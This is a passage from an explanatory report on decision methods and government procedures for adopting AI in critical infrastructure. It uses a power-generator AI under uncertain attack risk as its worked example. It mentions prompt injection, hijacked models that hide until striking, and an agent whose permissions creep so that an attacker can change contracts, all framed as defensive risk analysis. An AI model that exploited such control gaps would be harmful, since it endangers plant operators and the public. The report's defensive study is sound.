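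The rule is the same as expected value if the set contains a single prior, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory also explains the choices Ellsberg observed with his urns. Somebody who thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 30% to 70% red balls, with the rest black, will value a bet on either color as if it had a 30% chance of winning, and would therefore prefer the 50–50 urn for both bets.

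The weak point is the choice of the range's upper limit. In the generator example, the worst prior is always the one with the highest q, so the decision depends entirely on whether that limit is above or below 9.6%. The operator had the same problem setting a maximum on what a criminal would gain from the generator. An operator worried about unlisted attacks can raise the upper limit on q to allow for them. This makes it more cautious the less it knows, which seems right, but two equally careful analysts could choose different limits and recommend different purchases.

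### Robust decision making

The rules so far take the list of options as given. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), written at RAND by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, proposed a method for improving the list, called robust decision making. Planners have since used it for problems such as the water supply of the Colorado River basin. Analysts look for an option that does acceptably well in a great many possible futures, without first agreeing on a forecast, and use a computer to find the futures in which it fails.

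For the generator, the steps would be as follows:

1. The operator and its advisers list the options, the things they are unsure about, and what counts as an acceptable result. Here they are unsure about p and about the damage from an attack on the full version, which could be $10 million if repairs go well or $100 million if a replacement takes years to arrive. A result is acceptable if the operator does not lose money.
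2. They calculate how each option does in every combination of those values. A real study may run thousands of combinations, but twelve are enough to show the idea.
3. They look for what the failures of an option have in common.
4. They design a new option that avoids those failures, test it in the same way, and repeat until further changes bring little improvement.
5. Only then do they discuss probabilities, and only for the futures in which the remaining options differ.

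The first three columns of results below are for the full version at different levels of damage. The last column is for the full version with the separate protective device described earlier, which costs $50,000 a year and limits the damage to $10 million. All results are in millions of dollars a year.

| p | Full, damage $10m | Full, damage $40m | Full, damage $100m | Limited | Full with device |
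|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 0 | −1.20 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 10% | −0.20 | −3.20 | −9.20 | 0.20 | −0.25 |

Without the device, the full version earns more than the limited one in six of the twelve futures but loses money in four. It loses money when p is 10%, or when p is 2% and damage is very high. With the device, it loses money only when p is 10%, and it earns more than the limited version whenever p is below about 4.4%.

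The advisers now have to decide only whether p could plausibly be above 4.4%, not whether it is above or below 1.05% or how long a replacement generator would take. The new question is easier, though still not easy. An operator that cannot rule out a value above 4.4% would keep the limited version, which makes money in all twelve futures.

The analyst chose the twelve futures, so "six of twelve" does not mean a 50% chance. Adding more rows with a high p would make the full version look worse without any new evidence. The method also assumes that the calculation is roughly right about how attacks cause losses. If it leaves out a kind of harm, such as an attack that spreads to other plants, thousands of runs will leave it out too.

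Robust decision making is still the most useful of these methods against unlisted attacks, because it leads analysts to look for protections, such as the device, that work in many situations.

### The precautionary principle

When nobody can measure a technology's danger, many people's first reaction is that those who want to introduce it should prove it safe. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle. A weaker form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

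The weak form is consistent with everything above. Under it, the generator operator should not wait for the first recorded attack on a power plant's AI before buying a $50,000 protective device. Few people would disagree, but the weak form doesn't specify how much precaution is enough, so it doesn't help the operator choose between the full and limited versions.

The strong form rules out the full version, because testers cannot prove that an AI system is safe from attacks they have not thought of. For the same reason, it rules out the limited version and any language model that reads documents from outsiders. A hospital that applied the principle to AI-supported breast screening would have to refuse it until somebody proved that no attacker could tamper with the results.

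The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone, because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. For example, AI-supported screening found more cancers than standard screening in the Swedish trial, so refusing it also risks serious harm, and nobody has proved that refusing is safe. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives clear answers only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They notice new and vivid dangers, such as a hacker controlling a hospital's computers, but overlook the harm from existing practice because nobody seems to have caused it. He also describes "probability neglect", in which people with strong feelings about a bad outcome pay little attention to how unlikely it is.

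The objection works against anyone who applies the principle to only one option. A defender can reply that some risks are worse than others, and that a rule can identify which. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst case would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option that avoids it, provided that this does not cost too much or create a comparable danger elsewhere. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made a similar proposal in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowing conditions from John Rawls. Gardiner considers maximin reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable results under the other options.

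These conditions separate operators who look the same in the payoff table. A small utility that a $40 million loss would bankrupt meets all three, since an extra $0.36 million in good years is no compensation for the risk of closing. A national company with fifty plants can absorb the loss and would be giving up about $18 million a year in good conditions by choosing the limited version everywhere. (It would need to check that one flaw could not disable all fifty plants at once, in which case it would be in the small utility's position.)

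Under the strong precautionary principle, whoever wants to adopt the AI bears the burden of proof for unlisted attacks. The principle places no similar burden on those who would keep the old system, despite that system's own unlisted faults. The Coast Guard cites *Laws of Fear* for a different point, that fear is itself a social harm and leads to others. An analyst could reasonably include public alarm in the damage from an attack on a hospital or a railway, but would then have to avoid counting the same fear again as a reason to ignore probabilities.

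### Fixed risk limits

Engineers who build nuclear plants, aircraft and railway signals often have to keep risk within a limit, however profitable the system would be. If a design exceeds the limit, they have to change or abandon it. The acceptable level of risk is set before anyone knows how much money a particular system would earn.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want such limits for AI in the armed forces and in critical infrastructure. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race with China to justify fast adoption at lower safety standards, and they call this cost-benefit argument skewed. They accept weighing risks against benefits, but want society to do it in advance, through legislatures, regulators and public debate, and then set a limit. They think engineers should measure the risk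 but not decide how much of it other people must accept.

This approach follows the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year, about the risk people routinely accept in daily life, and a design target of one per 100 million. Suppose an attack that wrecks the generator has a 10% chance of killing the engineer on duty. The engineer's yearly risk of death is then a tenth of p, so p must not exceed 0.1% if the risk is to stay within Starr's upper limit. With p at 0.5%, the full version would earn $0.6 million a year after expected losses but would still be unacceptable.

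The ceiling on p depends on whose limit the operator uses. Mueller and Stewart treat a risk as unacceptable once it reaches one death per 100,000 people a year, which would lower the ceiling to 0.01%. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested a limit of one in 1,000 for workers, which would raise the ceiling to 1%, and one in 10,000 for the public. With a fixed limit, people still have to argue about benefits when they set it, but not in each decision.

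Starr also distinguished individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. The difference matters when AI systems share a flaw. If a hundred plants use the same model, the risk to each engineer may be within the limit while the chance that all hundred plants fail at once is far above what a government would accept. Limits for AI in critical domains would therefore have to cover both kinds of risk.

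To turn a limit into a requirement for equipment, engineers use safety integrity levels. Each level is a range for the probability that a protective system fails when somebody needs it. The levels Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce are:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
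| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose a regulator allows a generator to be wrecked at most once in 20,000 years of operation. If the probability that attackers take control of the AI is 2% a year, the protective device has to reduce the risk by a factor of 400, which is level 2. If the probability is 20%, the factor is 4,000, which is level 3. An operator that knows nothing about this probability can assume that an attacker takes control every year, which raises the factor to 20,000, or level 4. The operator can therefore make up for not knowing the probability by installing better equipment. But that equipment can be very expensive, and engineers seldom reach level 4 with a single device, so the operator might find it cheaper to disconnect the AI from the controls.

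No operator could show that the AI itself meets such a level. As a rule of thumb, showing that its failure rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tried. Khlaaf and Myers West make a related criticism of AI companies' red-teaming, in which testers probe a general-purpose model for harmful answers. They argue that these tests cannot establish safety for a particular use, because nobody has specified the setting, the hazards or the limit the system is supposed to meet.

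Even for a mechanical device, the levels describe random failures, but an attacker who can read the maintenance calendar will strike while the device is out of service. The operator has to keep such information from the AI or shut the generator down whenever the device is under repair.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard for AI in defence, arguing that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This rejection is the most debatable part of their position if it extends to civilian uses. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers, and a regulator that banned them for exceeding a fixed limit would leave passengers with more dangerous drivers. But that comparison does not cover an attack on the whole fleet, which no group of human drivers could suffer. A regulator could sensibly require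 both a better average safety record than human drivers and a limit on how many cars one attack could affect.

Such limits usually come with a further duty to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In British practice, an operator may stop only when the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. This is a cost-benefit test deliberately weighted towards safety, and it applies only to systems that already meet the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that agreeing on limits for a technology can take years or decades. No limits have yet been agreed for attacks on AI, so an operator that wants a fixed limit now has to borrow one from nuclear power or industrial safety, or choose its own.

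## Staged adoption and what can be learned from it

Under the decision rules so far, the generator operator chooses once. In practice, the operator could run one version for a year and then choose again, knowing more. When a choice is hard to undo and knowledge will improve, keeping the choice open has value in itself, which economists call option value. An analysis that compares the options only once, using today's estimates, leaves this value out.

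### Where the idea comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of quasi-option value for decisions about developing natural land. Claude Henry reached it separately the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but an owner who waits can still clear it later, after learning whether its plants contain valuable genetic information. Comparing the average values of forest and farmland as estimated today therefore understates the case for waiting.

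For a choice between two options with uncertain results F and L, the option value is:

**option value = E[max(F, L)] − max(E[F], E[L])**

E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then picks the better option. The second is the average result for someone who has to pick using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because decision-makers can always ignore what they have learned.

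*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this is the same quantity investors use to value the right to postpone a project. Postponing has value only if the investor learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that any analysis that correctly includes the later choice already counts option value, so adding it as a separate benefit counts it twice. They also stress that option value does not always justify waiting, since the earnings lost in the meantime can be larger.

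### Ten years of the generator

Suppose the operator puts a 5% probability on the bad state in the earlier payoff table, where p is 10%. In the good state, p is 0.1%. The table below adds up ten years of expected results, without discounting. In the last two rows, the operator learns the true attack rate by the end of the first year and runs the better version from then on.

| Plan | First year | Next nine years | Total |
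|---|---|---|---|
| Limited version for good | $0.39m | $3.49m | $3.88m |
| Full version for good | $0.56m | $5.06m | $5.62m |
| Limited version first, then a free choice | $0.39m | $6.59m | $6.98m |
| Full version first, then a free choice | $0.56m | $6.59m | $7.15m |

The option value is $1.53 million, the difference between $6.59 million and $5.06 million. All of it comes from the 5% of cases in which the operator discovers that attacks are common and gives up the full version, saving $3.4 million a year for nine years.

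Starting small has no benefit here, because it costs the operator about $174,000 in the first year and the last two plans are otherwise identical. The staged plan is better than a permanent commitment because the operator can stop using the AI and learns when to do so.

Starting small is sometimes the better choice. If the probability of the bad state is above the earlier threshold of 9.6%, the limited version is better even in the first year. A small utility may also be unable to bear the first year's risk. Under the 5% prior, the full version has a 0.6% chance of a $40 million loss in that year, and a company bankrupted by that loss could not use the exit afterwards.

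In the third case, the operator cannot leave the full version once it has installed it. The choice is then between $5.62 million and $6.98 million, and the limited first year is clearly better. It would remain better as long as the probability of the bad state was above about 1%.

Economists have had much the same argument about AI in general. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the risks. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that this conclusion depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI, while Gans's assumes that they learn from use, so wider use reveals harm sooner.

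Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, the best choice is full adoption or none, whereas partial adoption can be best when adoption is irreversible. Suppose adoption is reversible and AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4. Full adoption in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. Society then continues only if AI is harmless, so the expected benefit in the second period is 0.7. The expected total is 0.5, so full adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

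Both this result and the generator table depend on the first period revealing the truth. A year of use might come close to doing that for ordinary harms, such as bad maintenance advice from the system, but it is much less likely to for attacks.

### What a quiet year teaches

Suppose the operator runs a system for a year and nobody attacks it successfully. The chance of such a year is 90% in the bad state and 99.9% in the good one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the bad state becomes:

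**(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.999) ≈ 4.5%**

Five years without a successful attack lower the probability only from 5% to 3%, and it takes 16 such years to bring it below 1%. A successful attack would be far more informative, raising the probability from 5% to 84%, but it would cost $40 million on the full version.

This nearly eliminates the advantage of a pilot. If an operator that could not later leave the full version spends a year on the limited one just to see whether anyone attacks, the plan is worth $5.60 million, slightly less than the $5.62 million from committing to the full version at once. The operator gives up $174,000 of earnings for information that improves the later decision by only about $150,000.

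An exit is useful even if the only warning is a real attack. An operator that starts with the full version and switches after the first successful attack can expect $6.20 million over ten years. That is $0.58 million more than with no exit, but well below $7.15 million.

An operator can learn about the AI's benefits from a pilot. The generator breaks down often, so a year of records should give some idea of whether the AI is on course to cut downtime by 25%, and engineers will soon know how many false alarms it raises. If the full version would earn much less than $0.8 million a year, the operator might reject it without learning anything about attackers. But a pilot that shows good benefits could be wrongly reported as evidence of security too.

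Safety engineers have long faced a similar problem with rare accidents. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a 2014 paper on software reliability, notes that Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights, while there might be only a thousand test flights before certification. That is too few to support a claim about the whole life of an aircraft type. The paper proposes requiring enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and then using that experience to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

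Researchers on driverless cars call this confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the vehicle will operate without failure for a limited period. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider a process like this inevitable, because any claim of very high safety made beforehand has a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

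Experience from one stage carries over only partly to the next. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and its assessors are 80% confident that it will be safer in a second city. They would still need another 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers in the second city.

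More driving in the first city doesn't solve this. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a calculation in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the first setting raise confidence about the second from 84.4% to only 89.9%, where it levels off. This limit depends partly on how sure the assessors were, before any driving, that the second setting was no more dangerous than the first. The generator operator would have to be much less sure of this about the full version, because it can do things the limited one cannot and is more attractive to attackers.

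These methods also need care when results are not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that without the assumption of independence, cautious confidence in a system can rise during failure-free testing, reach a peak and then fall. A very long run of successes may indicate that the tests were all alike. Similarly, many years without incident at the generator may have a single cause, such as one criminal group's lack of interest, which could change suddenly.

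### Paying for better information

The operator can pay for information about the attack rate instead of waiting for attacks to happen, and the ten-year example shows the most that information could be worth. If the operator had to commit to one version today, knowing the true attack rate first would raise the expected result from $5.62 million to $7.32 million. In that case, no test or report on the attack rate could be worth more than the difference of $1.70 million, and an imperfect one would be worth less.

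Suppose a red team would break into the system 80% of the time in the bad state and 10% of the time in the good one. If the team succeeds, the probability of the bad state rises to 30% and the operator buys the limited version. If the team fails, the probability drops to 1.2% and the operator buys the full version. The test is worth about $1.02 million, not counting the value of fixing any flaws the team finds.

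That figure depends on how well the test distinguishes between the two states. The good state may be good only because nobody is interested in attacking the generator, so the system could still be easy to break. If testers would succeed half the time even in the good state, a break-in raises the probability of the bad state to only 7.8%, below the 9.6% at which the operator would change its decision. The operator would buy the full version whatever the testers found, so the test has no value for this decision.

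An advantage of red teaming is that testers can work on a copy of the AI before the plant relies on it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get only by going ahead, such as whether an offshore field contains oil, from information that separate research can supply. The operator can learn about weaknesses through research, but not much about attackers' interest.

**Monitoring.** *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that if near misses are much more common than accidents, a developer who tracks them and corrects their causes can gain confidence faster than losses accumulate. For attacks on AI, the near misses are failed attacks. Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds, so the bad state means about two attempts a year and the good state one every 50 years. If the operator's monitoring notices half of all attempts, a year with none noticed lowers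 the probability of the bad state from 5% to 1.9%, compared with 4.5% without monitoring. Monitoring is then worth roughly $0.8 million to an operator that plans a limited year followed by a permanent choice. It requires engineers to separate attempts aimed at the plant from the junk traffic that any connected system receives.

**Shared incident reports.** If the operator and 19 other utilities run the same system and all report honestly, a year without a successful attack at any of them lowers the probability to about 0.65%. This raises the value of the limited first year from $5.60 million to $6.73 million, so the reports are worth up to $1.1 million. But if operators recognise only one successful attack in five and disclose a quarter of those, as in an earlier example, a year with no reports from any of the 20 leaves the probability at 4.5%, no lower than after one utility's own quiet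 year. The same is true if the systems share one flaw that attackers would use against all of them at once, because 20 quiet years then provide no more evidence than one.

Sharing also gives each utility an incentive to let others go first, because it would prefer to learn from its neighbours' experience with the full version before buying it. If they all wait, none of them will have any experience with it to share.

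The operator should not add these values together, because each source of information leaves less to learn from the others. Limiting the damage from an attack also makes information less valuable. With the $50,000 protective device, which cuts that damage to $10 million, learning the truth after the first year is worth about $0.2 million instead of $1.53 million. Committing to the full version with the device is worth $6.91 million over ten years, more than any of the plans above that rely on imperfect information. Gans likewise concludes that when knowledge comes from reversible use, society gains less from learning the more it invests in limiting harm.

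### The guidance of May 2026

Six government agencies recommend staged adoption in their joint guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that, until security practices and tests mature, organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

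The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks at first, and to increase the agents' access and autonomy in phases. Continuous evaluation should determine when to expand a system's role and when to cut it back. Developers should keep earlier versions so that operators can go back to one that worked, and permissions should tighten automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

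An operator that followed this advice would not buy the full generator system now, because running a generator is not a low-risk task. In the ten-year table, starting with the full system comes out ahead, at least if the exit works and the truth emerges within a year. The agencies have good reasons to recommend more caution. They are responsible for the hospital and the water company as well as the operator, and they doubt that current tests can validate an agent's security. However, they do not say how much evidence would justify moving to the next phase, which is the hardest part of the decision.

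Their most useful suggestion for the generator is to classify individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The AI could order a spare part on its own, because the engineer can cancel the order the next morning. It would need her approval to restart a generator with a worn bearing, because nobody can undo the damage. The operator can then expand the system's permissions one at a time.

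The guidance is not binding, but National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that such documents could help establish duties of care. An operator that gave an agent control of a generator on the first day might then find that decision harder to defend in court.

### When the exit closes

Staged adoption is worth little if the operator cannot go back. Leaving the full version might mean paying off a long contract, rebuilding controls that engineers designed around the AI and replacing staff who have left. With a 5% chance of needing to leave, starting with the full version is still the better plan unless leaving costs more than about $3.5 million, in which case the limited first year is better. The operator should therefore get a price for leaving before it signs the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to offer good terms.

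Abandoning the AI tends to become more expensive as engineers retire or lose their manual skills. It also brings less benefit if the operator learns the true attack rate late. Abandoning the AI adds $1.53 million to the plan's value if the operator learns the rate after one year, but only $0.85 million if it takes five. Running the generator without the AI for two weeks a year would reduce net benefit by about $30,000, but it would keep manual skills in use and show how long the switch takes.

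Attackers who wait are a more serious problem because they can make a pilot without incidents uninformative. If every capable attacker ignores the limited version and waits for the full one, such a pilot leaves the probability of the bad state at exactly 5%. A staged plan can even encourage waiting. If the operator announces that the AI will get control of the generator after two years without an incident, someone who wants to wreck the generator has a good reason to avoid causing any until then. Criminals who need money may not be that patient, but a hostile state could be. The operator can reduce the problem by making expansion depend on things the attacker doesn't control, such as a working interlock and the results of a new red-team test on the version it is about to install.

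Pilots can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. The agencies describe an invented company that lets an agent handle purchasing and, to avoid delays, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to that agent can change contracts and approve payments. Something similar could happen at the generator through requests that each look small next to what the AI already does. An engineer tired of approving routine shutdowns might ask for them to become automatic, and a similar request about restarts might follow a few months later.

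The simplest protection is to make permissions expire. If the AI's authority to order a shutdown ends every six months unless someone outside the project renews it, the AI loses that authority when people are inattentive. The reviewer should have conditions for renewal that were written before the pilot began, since by the time of the review the plant will have savings to protect and probably no attacks to report.

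## Suitability tests and official assessments before deployment

An operator that adopts AI in stages must decide before each stage how much authority to give the system. In his Belfer Center report, Marcus Comiter proposed an "AI suitability test" for making this decision. Governments have since written their own procedures, and American agencies have had to apply one to systems they were already using. The procedures differ most in what a decision-maker must do when nobody can estimate the risk of an attack.

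### Comiter's five questions

The test asks an organisation to answer five questions before it builds or buys an AI system:

1. **Value.** What economic and social benefit will the system bring? The organisation should be able to justify its answer to an auditor.
2. **Ease of attack.** How hard would it be to attack the system?
3. **Damage.** How likely is an attack, and what harm would it do?
4. **Opportunity cost.** What does the organisation lose by not using the system?
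5. **Alternatives.** Could something other than AI do the job at a similar cost?

Comiter illustrates the second question with an air force that wants AI to recognise enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. Even if the air force keeps its training data secret, the enemy can record the signatures of its own aircraft, train a similar system and practise attacking it. He concludes that AI may be a poor choice for this task.

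The answers should lead to a level of AI use, from full autonomy, through various degrees of human supervision, to no AI at all. Comiter compares this scale to the car industry's levels of automated driving. A system that is easy to attack can still pass if an attack would do little harm or there is no good alternative, as he argued for the social network's content filter.

He also wants organisations to test the AI they already use. If a system is too vulnerable for its current level of autonomy, they should update it promptly and in some cases switch it off until it is updated. Switching off a system is harder than refusing a new one, because the staff who could do the work without AI may have left by then.

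Comiter links the test to liability. After an attack, regulators would consider how seriously the organisation had taken its suitability test, and might be more lenient if it had made a good-faith effort. This gives organisations a reason to do the test, but a weaker reason to do it honestly, because a company could win leniency with a long report written to support a decision its managers had already made.

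Two of the questions overlap. The full version of the generator system is worth $0.8 million a year before attack losses, so an operator that rejects it has an opportunity cost of the same $0.8 million. Including both the benefit and the opportunity cost would count the same money twice. The fourth question adds to the analysis only when rejecting the system causes a further loss, such as from attacks on older computers that the AI would have prevented.

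The more serious gap is that Comiter gives no rule for a question that nobody can answer. He wants the organisation to weigh the answers "once each of these questions have been sufficiently answered", and suggests red-team exercises and advice from the police, academics and think tanks. These will help with some questions but cannot show how often unknown attackers will try. He also treats likelihood as part of the question about damage, so an organisation could answer all five questions without writing down a probability, much as federal agencies did in the 17 risk assessments that GAO reviewed in 2024.

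### The generator system, question by question

The operator can make the gap visible by recording how well it knows each answer. In this table, likelihood has its own row.

| Question | Full version | Limited version | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per year, before attack losses | $0.8m | $0.4m | Bounded, until a pilot shows the real savings |
| Ease of attack | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Unknown for attacks the testers did not try |
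| Damage from a successful attack | $40m, or $10m with the protective device | At most $2m | Bounded by what the AI can physically do |
| Yearly probability of a successful attack | 0.1% to 5% | 0.1% to 5% | Unknown, since the upper figure is a guess |
| Opportunity cost | Nothing beyond the lost value | Nothing beyond the lost value | Known |
| Best alternative | Alarm system, $0.35m a year | Alarm system, $0.35m a year | Known |

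Comiter's instructions end here, with two answers missing. One way to continue is to ask how much better or worse than the alarm system each choice could be across the whole range of probabilities.

| Choice | Compared with the alarm system if p is 0.1% | If p is 5% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | +$0.41m | −$1.55m | −$7.55m |
| Full version with protective device | +$0.39m | −$0.10m | −$1.60m |
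| Limited version | +$0.05m | −$0.05m | −$0.35m |

An operator that trusts its 5% ceiling could reasonably buy the full version with the device, because it would gain far more in the good case than it would lose in the bad one. An operator that worries about unlisted attacks has less reason to trust the ceiling and should also consider the last column. It would then choose the limited version or the alarm system, and the financial difference between those two is small.

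The table also shows a problem with Comiter's scale, which runs from full autonomy to no AI. The full version has the same autonomy with or without the device, so both would get the same place on the scale, even though the device removes three-quarters of the damage. A suitability test should therefore specify the limits the AI must work within as well as how much supervision it needs.

Comiter also recommends two steps that don't require estimating the probability of an attack. The first is to write a response plan before an attack happens. The second is to map which systems use the same data or models, so that when an attacker compromises one, its owner knows immediately which others to isolate. If a hundred utilities had the same flaw, such a map could shorten the response by days.

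### What official procedures require when the risk is unknown

US federal agencies must follow OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually called M-25-21. It replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, and CISA and its partners refer operators to it in their December 2025 guidance on operational technology. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

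| Procedure | Who must follow it | What to do if attack risk cannot be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (replaced) | US federal agencies | Do not use the AI without showing that benefits outweigh risks |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | An official may accept the risk by signing for it |
| NIST framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Record what cannot be measured, then decide |
| December 2025 guidance | Nobody; it is voluntary | Keep people in control and keep a way back to the old system |
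| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | The supplier must judge the remaining risk acceptable |

Under the US memo M-24-10, an agency had to compare an AI system's expected benefits with its potential risks, and was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. It also had to show through testing that it had reduced the risks sufficiently. An agency that could not estimate the risk of attack would have struggled to meet either requirement.

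M-25-21 keeps much of the procedure but not that comparison. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure or for industrial equipment that could seriously injure someone. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, write an impact assessment and have a colleague who did not help develop the system review the assessment. An official then signs to accept the risk. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the AI.

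OMB lists deliberate manipulation of AI among the sources of risk, but it does not require agencies to estimate how probable it is. The cost analysis in the impact assessment needs to cover only direct costs and expected savings. An agency could therefore complete the analysis correctly and still leave out losses from attacks, which the generator business case published by CISA and its partners also omits.

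If a federal agency owned the generator, it could not have shown under M-24-10 that the full version's benefits outweighed its risks, because that version breaks even at a p of 2%, which is inside the agency's range of 0.1% to 5%. Under M-25-21, an official could sign off on the same system with the same evidence. The limited version could pass under either memo because it breaks even at 20%, which is above that range.

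Signing has some value because an investigator can later ask the signer why they accepted the risk, but it adds no information about the attackers. OMB also encourages agencies to choose a signer who is accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. At the plant, this would be the manager whose job is to reduce downtime.

Agencies can avoid parts of the procedure. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, though agencies should still apply the rules where feasible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding, in writing, that it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, so it leaves out many military uses.

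Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation sets up responsibilities and policies (govern), describes the system and its setting (map), assesses the risks (measure) and acts on them (manage). NIST addresses risks that can't be measured more directly than the other bodies do. It warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low, and asks organisations to document such risks. It also asks them to consider alternatives to AI and to prepare for previously unidentified risks.

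NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Two operators could follow it equally well, both record the probability of attack as unknown, and make opposite decisions about whether to deploy the full version of the system.

In their guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partners rely more on engineering than on measurement. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to test AI first on separate equipment that cannot affect the plant. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, for example when the AI's outputs become too inaccurate or unsafe. They say that contracts should let the operator turn AI features off, and that vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

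A performance threshold works better against faults than against attackers, who can keep a hijacked AI's forecasts accurate until the day of the attack. The agencies' firmest advice, which does not depend on detecting a problem, is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise this because these models are unreliable and sometimes invent information, but following the advice would also protect an operator against a hijacked model.

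The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing. An operator has few specialised standards for judging whether its generator AI is secure enough.

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The full version would probably qualify, because a malfunction could endanger people or property, but the limited version might not. Suppliers of high-risk AI must identify the "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks and reduce them to a level they judge acceptable. They must also protect the system against attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, as far as the circumstances require.

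Prompt injection is now clearly foreseeable, but a supplier can comply fully without allowing for unlisted attacks, because they are not foreseeable. However, the Act requires suppliers to keep collecting information after the sale and to update their assessment. An operator must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk, suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

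Two of the Act's exceptions weaken the checks on AI used in infrastructure. Public bodies and some private companies have to assess how high-risk AI will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, but not when the AI is a safety component of infrastructure. Suppliers of such components can generally certify their own compliance without outside inspection.

The Act originally required these high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An operator should check which date applies to its system before relying on a supplier's documents.

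### What American agencies did at the deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. This deadline is the best available test of whether pre-deployment assessments change decisions, and the results are mixed.

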